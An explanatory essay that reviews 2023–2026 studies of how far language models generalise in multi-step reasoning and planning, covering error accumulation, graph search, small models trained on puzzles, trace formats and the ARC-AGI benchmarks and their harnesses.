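A model with 99% accuracy per step has about an even chance of completing a 69-step puzzle without error. At 99.9% accuracy the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, can let a model complete puzzles ten times as long at the same success rate.

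Execution alone was enough to make accuracy collapse. Without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time, but accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, the open model Qwen3 32B. Accuracy on each new step also declined as the conversation went on, and Sinha and colleagues found out why by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest open models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, apparently because a model trained to continue text also continues the pattern of its own errors. Larger models were no less affected.

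Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their traces didn't refer back to those answers. The effect is therefore unlikely to explain Apple's results. The effect also requires an earlier mistake, and Apple's simulator failed each attempt at the first one. At most, wrong drafts in the trace may have led to errors in the final list.

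Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of additions that each model could complete at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Additions in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, while DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get beyond six without a chain of thought.

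Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, including in Apple's study. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it explains every failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per addition. If it moved disks as accurately, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 62% of the time, but it consistently failed in the Spanish experiment. Moving a disk may be harder than adding a number, since the model has to work out which disk to move. Numbers can also be summed in any order, so a model can split the work into independent parts.

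### When the model has to search

A solver that knows the procedure can do the additions or the Tower of Hanoi without choosing between alternatives. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a task that requires such choices. A model receives a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another. In their small example, point 5 leads to points 3 and 4, point 3 leads to 6, and point 4 leads to 1. To get from 5 to 6, the solver must look two steps ahead to choose between points 3 and 4.

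They call this number the lookahead. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a later study that adapts the same dataset, defines it as the smallest number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the correct next step. Breadth-first search explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Lookahead differs from path length. A single chain of a thousand points has a lookahead of one, because each point leads to only one other.

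DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99% on an older benchmark of such problems, but its average lookahead was below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues raised the lookahead to as high as 800, with between 2 and 16 branches at the start. The accuracy of both models dropped abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. The full o3 model, which they could afford to test only on small samples, solved 10% of the problems with two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and none with more branches. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits and, as in Apple's study, wrote less on the harder problems.

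When the researchers turned the links into sentences such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf" and asked only for the next step of a proof, accuracy began to fall sharply between lookaheads of 10 and 64. It levelled off at about a half with two branches and about a quarter with four, as guessing would.

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models don't generalise to problems more complex than their training examples. But the researchers had no access to the training data, and their other results suggest that execution is at least part of the problem. They also tested the models on single chains, which require no search. Accuracy was higher but still fell quickly as the chains grew. When the researchers listed the links in path order, every model was almost perfect. The path was just as long, but the models no longer had to find each link in a shuffled list.

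DeepSeek-R1's traces show the same weakness. The researchers read 20 traces in which the model wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 it had overlooked a link in the middle of the search, and in five it had missed a branch at the start. After that it usually reasoned consistently, but on the wrong branch. Among 20 traces that ended in a wrong path, 16 contained an invented link. These errors are consistent with a model that can search but misreads the list of links. They may also explain some of the shorter traces, because a search that loses the right branch soon runs out of links to follow.

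A reliable search would recheck the list before declaring that no path exists, so these errors are still failures even if they are slips. Better lookup shouldn't help much if models lack a search method. But if they fail because they misread one link in a few hundred, a modest gain in lookup accuracy should let them solve much longer puzzles before their success rate drops sharply.

### Newer models

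All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Quanta Magazine published Bubeck's July 2026 claim that the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards, but no test results to support it. He blamed a training quirk for the results of Apple's experiment, but Tal Linzen's laboratory published similar results, which the quirk would also have to explain.

The claim is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.5, was already about 99.99% accurate per step on the running totals. At that rate it would complete the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time, if it moved disks as reliably as it added numbers. Frontier models have also written valid plans of several hundred steps for competition problems, which shows that they no longer generally fail on long sequences. Kambhampati could still reply that training has moved the inference horizon.

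The standard Tower of Hanoi is a poor way to settle that disagreement, because a few lines of code can print the full solution for every size Apple used, and a developer could easily include all those solutions in the training data. Random starting positions would make a better test. Ten disks have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ legal arrangements on three pegs, and the same recursive idea solves the puzzle from any of them.

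## Experiments in which the training data are known

Even when a test uses random starting positions, only the model's developer could say whether they were in the training data. Some researchers therefore train small models themselves, on data they have chosen. Because they know every problem in that data, they can measure how far the models generalise beyond it.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. The training data were a million solutions, which a teaching program had produced from random starting boards. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But it failed on a board one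 move from the solution. Given a board already in order, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the goal, but no training text *started* with one. The easiest starting boards were therefore among those least like the starting boards in training, and testing only harder puzzles would not have revealed the failure.

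### New problems, new domains and longer routes

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, ran a direct test with PDDL. They took Qwen3 1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters already trained on general text, and trained it further on 40,000 problems from ten domains, including Blocksworld. Each problem came with a plan from a classical planner, and the model learned to write the plan directly, without a chain of thought. They tested it on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and 500 from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

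| Version | Valid plans, familiar domains | Valid plans, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and format | 82.9% | 0% |
| Random names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Shortened plan format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Shortened format, then rewards from a plan checker | 78.1% | 0% |

The failed plans for the new domains used correct notation and seldom broke an action's preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned something about how actions work in general, but not how to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

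The second and third versions tested how much the model relied on the surface form of the text. Random names, which changed from one problem to the next in both training and testing, lowered the average score by 11.5 points. With this change, the score in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%, while Blocksworld rose from 90% to 100%. The shortened format left out only time stamps, brackets and an end marker, yet Blocksworld fell to 4%. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers trained each version only once, and scores could change a lot during training. With the ordinary format, Blocksworld went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three passes through the data.

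In the last version, the checker VAL gave a reward of 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal and −0.1 for an illegal one. The score on familiar domains rose from about 52% to 78%, but the model still solved no problems in the new domains. The training problems did not require the model to develop a method that works across domains.

Zero out of 500 is a clear result for this model but weak evidence about planning in general. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that ten domains may be too few for a model to learn what all domains have in common. The model also had to begin its plan without first working anything out.

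In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that an even simpler model could handle one kind of novelty but not another. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some links missing. The network first trained on random walks over all the maps, where it could learn which points were neighbours, and then on shortest routes from only one map. Each question gave just a start and an end, and the model answered directly with a list of compass directions.

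The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had never seen one. It averaged 94% on three other maps even when the training examples covered about 16% of the training map. It had therefore learned something about shortest routes that it could apply to other maps, although the random walks had already exposed it to those maps.

Results differed for routes longer than any in training. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two halves, each of a length that had appeared in training, and asked for the halves separately.

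| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If the model's only problem had been occasional mistakes on short stretches, it should have solved almost every long route whose halves it could solve. It solved only 59% of the longest such routes. An accumulation of small errors may explain much of the Tower of Hanoi results, but it can't explain this. However, the comparison makes the halves slightly too easy, because asking for them separately tells the model one point on the shortest route.

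When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up only about 1% of the training data, success on routes of 30 steps rose to nearly 90%. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding routes of 80 steps made performance worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning never beat the best model trained on examples. Sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest raised scores, but scores still fell as routes grew longer.

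The study also compared ways of spending a fixed training budget. With a small budget, training on one solution to each of many questions led to 94% success on new maps, while training on 32 solutions to each of fewer questions led to 82%. Covering more points on the map also helped more than combining the same points in more ways. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 1,000 mathematics questions about gains and losses. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with questions that needed the widest range of operations, but only to 74% with more questions on fewer sets of operations.

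### The format of the trace

Neither of these planning experiments let the model write out its working. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the working and found that it made a large difference. In their task, FrozenLake, the model must guide a player across a grid to a treasure without falling into a lake. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which accepts images as well as text, on 1,000 maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares. They then tested it on maps of up to 10 × 10, with the treasure further away than in any training map.

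| Map given as | Trace in training | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Description of each choice | 80% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Description of each choice | 91% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Description and updated coordinates | 95% | 83% |
| Coordinates | The steps of A* search | 98% | 74% |

On familiar map sizes, the four versions with coordinates perform similarly. On larger maps, two usually succeed and the other two nearly always fail. The traces in the successful versions record either the player's position after every move or the squares the search has already visited, so the model doesn't have to keep track of this in some other way. Training on every shortest solution to the same 1,000 maps, rather than one solution each, raised the 83% to 91%.

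But the success didn't extend well to more complicated routes. Most shortest routes in training needed only one or two directions, such as right and down. When a lake forces the player to double back, the shortest route needs three or four. The version that imitated A* solved 48% of larger maps that needed three directions and 17% of those that needed four. The number of turns mattered even more. This version solved 11% of maps with five turns and 1% of those with eight. It also solved only 52% of four-direction maps of familiar sizes, so map size doesn't fully explain the failures.

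The model wrote traces that looked like a search, but its success still depended on the shapes of the routes it had seen in training. If it had learned A*, how often a route turned would not have mattered. Training on 1,000 extra maps whose routes needed moves in four directions raised its success on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%.

### Fragments of solutions

The idea that language models piece together parts of familiar solutions owes much to *Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). They represent a calculation as a graph in which each point is a value and each arrow leads to the result of an operation. To calculate 7 × 49, for example, we first work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 makes 34, so the answer is 343.

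Suppose a model's training data include worked calculations of 7 × 49 = 343 and 7 × 25 = 175, and the model is then given 7 × 249 for the first time. The first steps are the same as in 7 × 49 and give the last two digits, 43, with 3 to carry. The remaining step, 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, is the same as the last step of 7 × 25. By joining these two fragments, the model can answer 1,743 without having learned how to multiply in general. Dziri and colleagues call this "linearized subgraph matching" and predict that it fails when the training data lack the right fragments.

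To test the idea, they trained GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which included nearly all the problems up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems within that size, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. When they trained it on written-out steps, it was again nearly perfect within the familiar range but failed completely outside it. They also continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

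Some partly correct answers had a simpler explanation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest. Dziri and colleagues predicted such shortcuts by calculating how much some part $X$ of the question reduces the uncertainty $H$ about a part $Y$ of the answer:

$$\mathrm{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

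The result is 0 if $X$ gives no information about $Y$ and 1 if $X$ completely determines $Y$. It is 1 when $Y$ is the last digit of a product and $X$ is the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. The models learned this shortcut for the last digit, and a less reliable one for the first digit.

Whether matching fragments amounts to multiplication depends on the size of the fragments. When a number is multiplied by a single digit, each step is one of only 900 possibilities, one for each combination of two digits and a carry from 0 to 8. A model that could always chain these steps correctly would be doing long multiplication. GPT-3 had memorised single operations but often failed to chain them correctly, so it seems to have depended on larger fragments.

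### Familiar operations in new combinations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tests composition under tighter control. The researchers trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

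The models were right every time on combinations that had appeared in training. When the researchers held back one of the four combinations, the models got 0.01% of the held-back problems right. Their first step was always correct, but they then continued as if the problem used a familiar combination. For example, shifting each letter of APPLE by 13 places twice gives APPLE again, but a model that shifted the letters once and then moved the first one to the end would answer CCYRN.

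In another experiment, the models trained only on shifting a letter and then moving it, and were tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could apply them in the order they had learned and still get the right answer.

These results are good evidence of pattern completion in these models. The paper's other main result, a score of 0% on operations that never appeared in training, is much less informative, because nothing in the training data showed what the new operations did. A person in the same position would also have scored zero. A PDDL problem in a new domain, by contrast, includes its rules.

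After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. But again, a little new data helped, and the models quickly learned to handle unfamiliar combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the examples in further training.

*OMEGA* studies the same question in mathematics, training Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per experiment. Training on easy problems helped with somewhat harder ones of the same type. On one family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at a higher level. The corresponding gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points.

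The model benefited much less when it had to combine two skills that it had practised separately. In one experiment it practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2 + 1)(x^3 - 1), \qquad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2 + 1)(x^2 - 4).$$

The answer is $x^2 + 1$, and training did not improve the model's performance on such problems. But this isn't quite a fair test of combining skills. The sample training problem asks for real roots, and $x^2 + 1$ has none. The model would also have needed to realise that polynomials have common divisors much as whole numbers do. When the two skills were more closely related, training raised accuracy on the combined problems by up to 15 points, so reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills to some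 extent.

OMEGA's hardest problems look familiar but need a different approach. A training problem might ask how many five-letter words we can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which we can answer by working through the cases. The test problem asks how many words of $n$ letters we can make from $n-1$ copies each of three letters. When $n$ is large, there are too many cases to work through, but the only impossible words are the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is $3^n - 3$. Accuracy on such problems mostly stayed near zero. In an experiment on matrices, training raised accuracy on the familiar kind by 56 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar kind from 70% to 40%, apparently because it reinforced a method that didn't suit the new problems.

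### When a proof gets in the way

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that a detailed trace can make a model worse at going beyond its training, although Neuhaus and colleagues' results might suggest that enough detail always helps. Tong and colleagues built a collection of 23 million statements in propositional logic and asked models whether each was true or false. One version of each model learned to write a proof before answering, and the other learned to answer immediately. Both trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, and the researchers tested them on statements with longer proofs. The models came from three open families and had up to 32 billion parameters.

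In the title, a "boule" is a broad, shallow task, with a great variety of statements that each need relatively few steps, and a "baguette" is a narrow, deep task, with little variety and long proofs. Writing a proof usually helped on boules, but it hurt on baguettes. Performance fell by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems about whether a number of pigeons can each have their own hole when each pigeon may use only some of the holes.

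The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes than the others, but they often failed to finish deep problems. The answer was only "true" or "false", so a model that answered immediately could do well by using a feature that tended to occur with one of the two answers. Hardly any planning problems allow this, since a 50-step plan is almost impossible to guess.

The researchers then studied a simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. Symbols form $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each, and the model must say whether one symbol comes before another in the same chain. For a network with a single layer of width $H$, the longest chains it could learn grew in proportion to $H$ when it answered immediately, but only to $\sqrt{H}$ when it first listed the symbols in a trace, because a longer list dilutes the effect of the one symbol that matters. With many chains, however,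 the trace was a great advantage. On pairs further apart than any in training, accuracy fell in proportion to $1/B^2$ without a trace but held steady with one.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan warn that this analysis doesn't fully explain the larger models' behaviour. Their models also imitated fixed proofs, whereas reinforcement learning lets a reasoning model develop traces of its own, including shorter ones.

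### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

A model can score almost perfectly on new problems of a familiar kind and still fail completely on slightly different ones, as happened with both Bhatia's puzzle and the ten PDDL domains. A high score of this sort therefore can't prove that a frontier model generalises. It is much harder to argue that frontier models must fail where small ones do, because Belcamino and colleagues' model solved none of 500 problems in new domains, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the randomly renamed problems even in domains it didn't seem to recognise.

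The evidence on whether model size matters is mixed. The letter experiments gave similar results for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, already trained on general text, followed the same trends after further training on the letter tasks. However, a larger model has no advantage if it has no information about what an operation does. Size did matter in FrozenLake, where the rules were clear. Neuhaus and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on the same maps with coordinate traces. On larger maps with distant treasures, the model with 0.8 billion parameters solved 50%, the one with 2 billion 61% and the one with 4 billion 90%.

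The same experiment suggests that a model may fail after narrow training because the training weakened an ability it already had. Before training on FrozenLake, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 78% of those larger maps. Training with coordinates and descriptions lowered this to 50%, although it greatly improved the other two models. If Neuhaus and colleagues had tested only the trained version, they would have underestimated what the original could do. Nobody outside Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, knows why the original did so well. Its earlier training data may have included similar puzzles.

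Synthetic tasks may also make the limits look sharper than they are elsewhere. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve artificial mazes. Its success in mazes ended abruptly at a certain path length, but on real-world maps it still occasionally solved paths of more than ten steps. Examples of individual failures can also become outdated quickly. The letter study's researchers quoted a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal one. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly.

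The ease of these repairs is the most important clue to what happens at scale. If a few examples are enough to extend a skill to longer routes or new combinations, a model trained on a large part of the internet will seldom lack them. An optimist can conclude that the failures of small models will mostly disappear. A sceptic can agree but argue that this is because the training data now cover the test, and that the model is no better than before at going beyond its data. Both would expect the same scores on almost any published benchmark.

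To decide between them, we would have to know how far a test lies from the training data. The letter study includes a theorem about this distance. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the training and test problems, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. If no problem can cost the model more than a loss of $B$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its expected loss on the test satisfies

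$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is its average loss on $n$ training problems. The theorem guarantees good results when $\Delta$ is small, but it doesn't predict bad ones when $\Delta$ is large. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the bound is at least $B$, which is the worst possible loss anyway. A combination of operations that never appeared in training has a $\Delta$ of 1, so the theorem is consistent with anything from a perfect score to total failure.

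The measure also gives every unseen problem the same distance, whether it differs from a training problem by one name or by all its rules. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't calculate even this crude distance for frontier models, because the training data are secret.

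## Unfamiliar games and open problems

Outsiders can't calculate how far a test is from a frontier model's training data, but they can choose tasks that had no solution for the model to copy. The ARC Prize Foundation employs designers to invent games for this purpose, and mathematics has many unsolved problems. Success at such a task rules out a memorised answer, but not long practice on similar tasks, which spoiled the Foundation's first two benchmarks.

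### How ARC's puzzles became familiar

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the Foundation keeps the puzzles used for official scores private. These precautions worked for about five years. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of a 2020 contest, which tried combinations of hand-written operations, solved only about 20% of the private puzzles, and that training larger language models on more text did not overcome the difficulty. The puzzles weren't hard for people, as *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1.

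The public and private puzzles turned out to be so similar that training on enough generated puzzles like the public ones would cover most of the private ones too. The team from the chipmaker NVIDIA that won the 2025 contest openly used generated puzzles and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. Faisal reports that a year later, a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. A network that small can't know much about the world, so specialised practice must contribute a lot to its score.

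Companies seldom disclose whether their frontier models have had such practice. The best clue is still that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. The code pairs ten colours with ten numbers arbitrarily, so a model guessing two of the pairings would get both right about once in 90 attempts. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

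A correct answer may not show that a model found the intended rule. In 2025 Melanie Mitchell's group tested reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles that each test one simple idea, such as inside and outside, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the final grid. When the grids came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules often used surface-level shortcuts and captured the intended idea much less often than people's rules did. When the grids came as images, accuracy dropped sharply, yet many of the stated rules were still right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the puzzles with text and understated it with images. A stated rule isn't always the rule that produced the answer, so we can't tell from this study how often the models relied on shortcuts.

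### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. Unlike a solver with a PDDL problem, the player gets only the starting state and has to discover the rest. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player should have learned.

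The designers took several steps to keep luck and memory from helping. Programs pressed keys at random for a million steps, and the designers required every level after the first to survive this without a win. They also tested whether two games were too similar by writing programs to solve them. Let $|P_A|$ and $|P_B|$ be the lengths of programs that solve games A and B separately, and $|P_{AB}|$ the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

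$$|P_{AB}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|P_A| + |P_B|\right).$$

Suppose two games each take a 300-line program to solve. If one 300-line program can solve both, the second game adds almost nothing new. If solving both takes 550 lines, the games share little.

This check compares the Foundation's games with one another but can't compare them with games that a developer has generated in private. As a further precaution, the Foundation published only 25 of the games and made the other 110 harder, with mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. It tests commercial models on 55 of these, the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for its annual contest.

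The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the model's score for the level is $(h_l/a_l)^2$, apart from a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with $n$ levels is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,(h_l/a_l)^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},$$

where a level that the model doesn't complete contributes nothing to the top line. Take a game with five levels. A model that matches people on the first two, needs twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores $(1 + 2 + 3 \times 0.25)/15 = 25\%$, although it has completed three levels out of five. The Foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need for a level.

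Low scores therefore look worse than they would if the Foundation counted completed levels. The human standard is also high. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using logs of the public games, that the average tester would score 48%.

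### From below 1% to nearly 100%

Scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly during 2026. The figures for the last three models in the table combine ARC Prize's list with Faisal's account of the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Higher score with another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
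| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from the spring to find out why models did so badly. Coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a winning strategy, and people then checked the findings.

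Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how to use it to win. In one game, the player has to copy a pattern by turning a container and pouring paint from it. By its fourth step, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the container, and by its sixth, the key that pours the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, the old arcade game with a bat and a ball, and wasted its moves testing rules that didn't apply. It applied a whole set of familiar rules because of a slight resemblance on the screen, which is the kind of mistake pattern completion would produce.

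A third kind of failure was harder to spot because it followed an initial success. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking and never recovered. A score based only on first levels would have suggested that the model understood the game.

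ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic's new model had finished five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, and the ARC Prize Foundation attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra went further and developed a shorthand for each game. In one of the model's notes, ARC Prize found the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two mechanisms that the model identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded where each control was on the screen, or that the player stood at (24,20), carried nothing and faced west. Astra's notes contained rules and plans, which the spring models hadn't worked out even though they had seen what the keys did.

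Neat notes could still describe a game wrongly, so the number of actions Astra took is better evidence that it understood the games. With the more favourable harness and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player with a false theory of a game would usually need extra moves. But the count doesn't include the computation between moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

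In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program checked its predictions against the screen. In effect, Astra wrote its own domain file by experiment and used ordinary software for the search, as a person might use a classical planner. The Foundation rightly attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

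### How much of the score belongs to the harness

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness. The two organisations had been arguing about such gaps since July.

OpenAI complained that the standard harness discarded its models' private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every action from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

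The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores aren't comparable because Opus 5 was tested on the harder semi-private games. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is sound evidence of how much the settings helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of which company's model was better.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe another harness, which gives the model more than a memory. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the same public games. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the model scored 13%, 38% and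 95% on the same games, depending on the software around it.

People supplied the method in the third case, though the model still had to discover the rules of each game. A harness can also contain knowledge of particular games, in which case its success may not carry over to others. A team at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind. The Foundation tested it with Opus 4.6 on other public games, where it raised the score on one game from zero to 97% and left another at zero.

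In comments published by The Decoder, François Chollet gives a sensible standard for separating these cases. He rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% meets this standard because it serves as a memory and contains no advice about games.

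ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and because the Foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it, choosing for itself which notes to keep. That is a reasonable demand, but it tests note-taking as well as learning. Human testers had no scratch pad either, though they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The score with memory is therefore more informative about whether a model can learn and plan in an unfamiliar game.

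Preserved reasoning may not be the main benefit of that harness. With Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% in the other. Most of the gain probably came from a better record of earlier play, though the model could still write down its working in its visible replies.

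Forgetting doesn't explain all the failures from the spring either. Opus 4.7 lost the game with the teleporting click because it held on to a false belief, which a better memory would also have preserved.

### Whether the games were really new to the models

The Foundation had warned in March that training on imitations of its games could raise a model's score. The games suit such training because they are small and a program can check whether the player has won. Developers had 25 public examples to imitate and a strong commercial reason to do so. No model had reached 1% in the spring, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later all passed 97% within ten weeks of one another.

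ARC Prize's list gives another reason for suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same two tests. Great skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another, at least under the harnesses ARC Prize used. The same could be true of the models that have now mastered the games.

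Several facts suggest that training isn't the whole explanation. The standard harness lowered the early scores, so the models' ability rose less abruptly than the scores in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol could already play the public games well in July when the software helped it write down and test its theories. Practice on similar games couldn't have taught Astra the rules of a private one, so it still had to find them by experiment, and it usually did so in fewer moves than people do.

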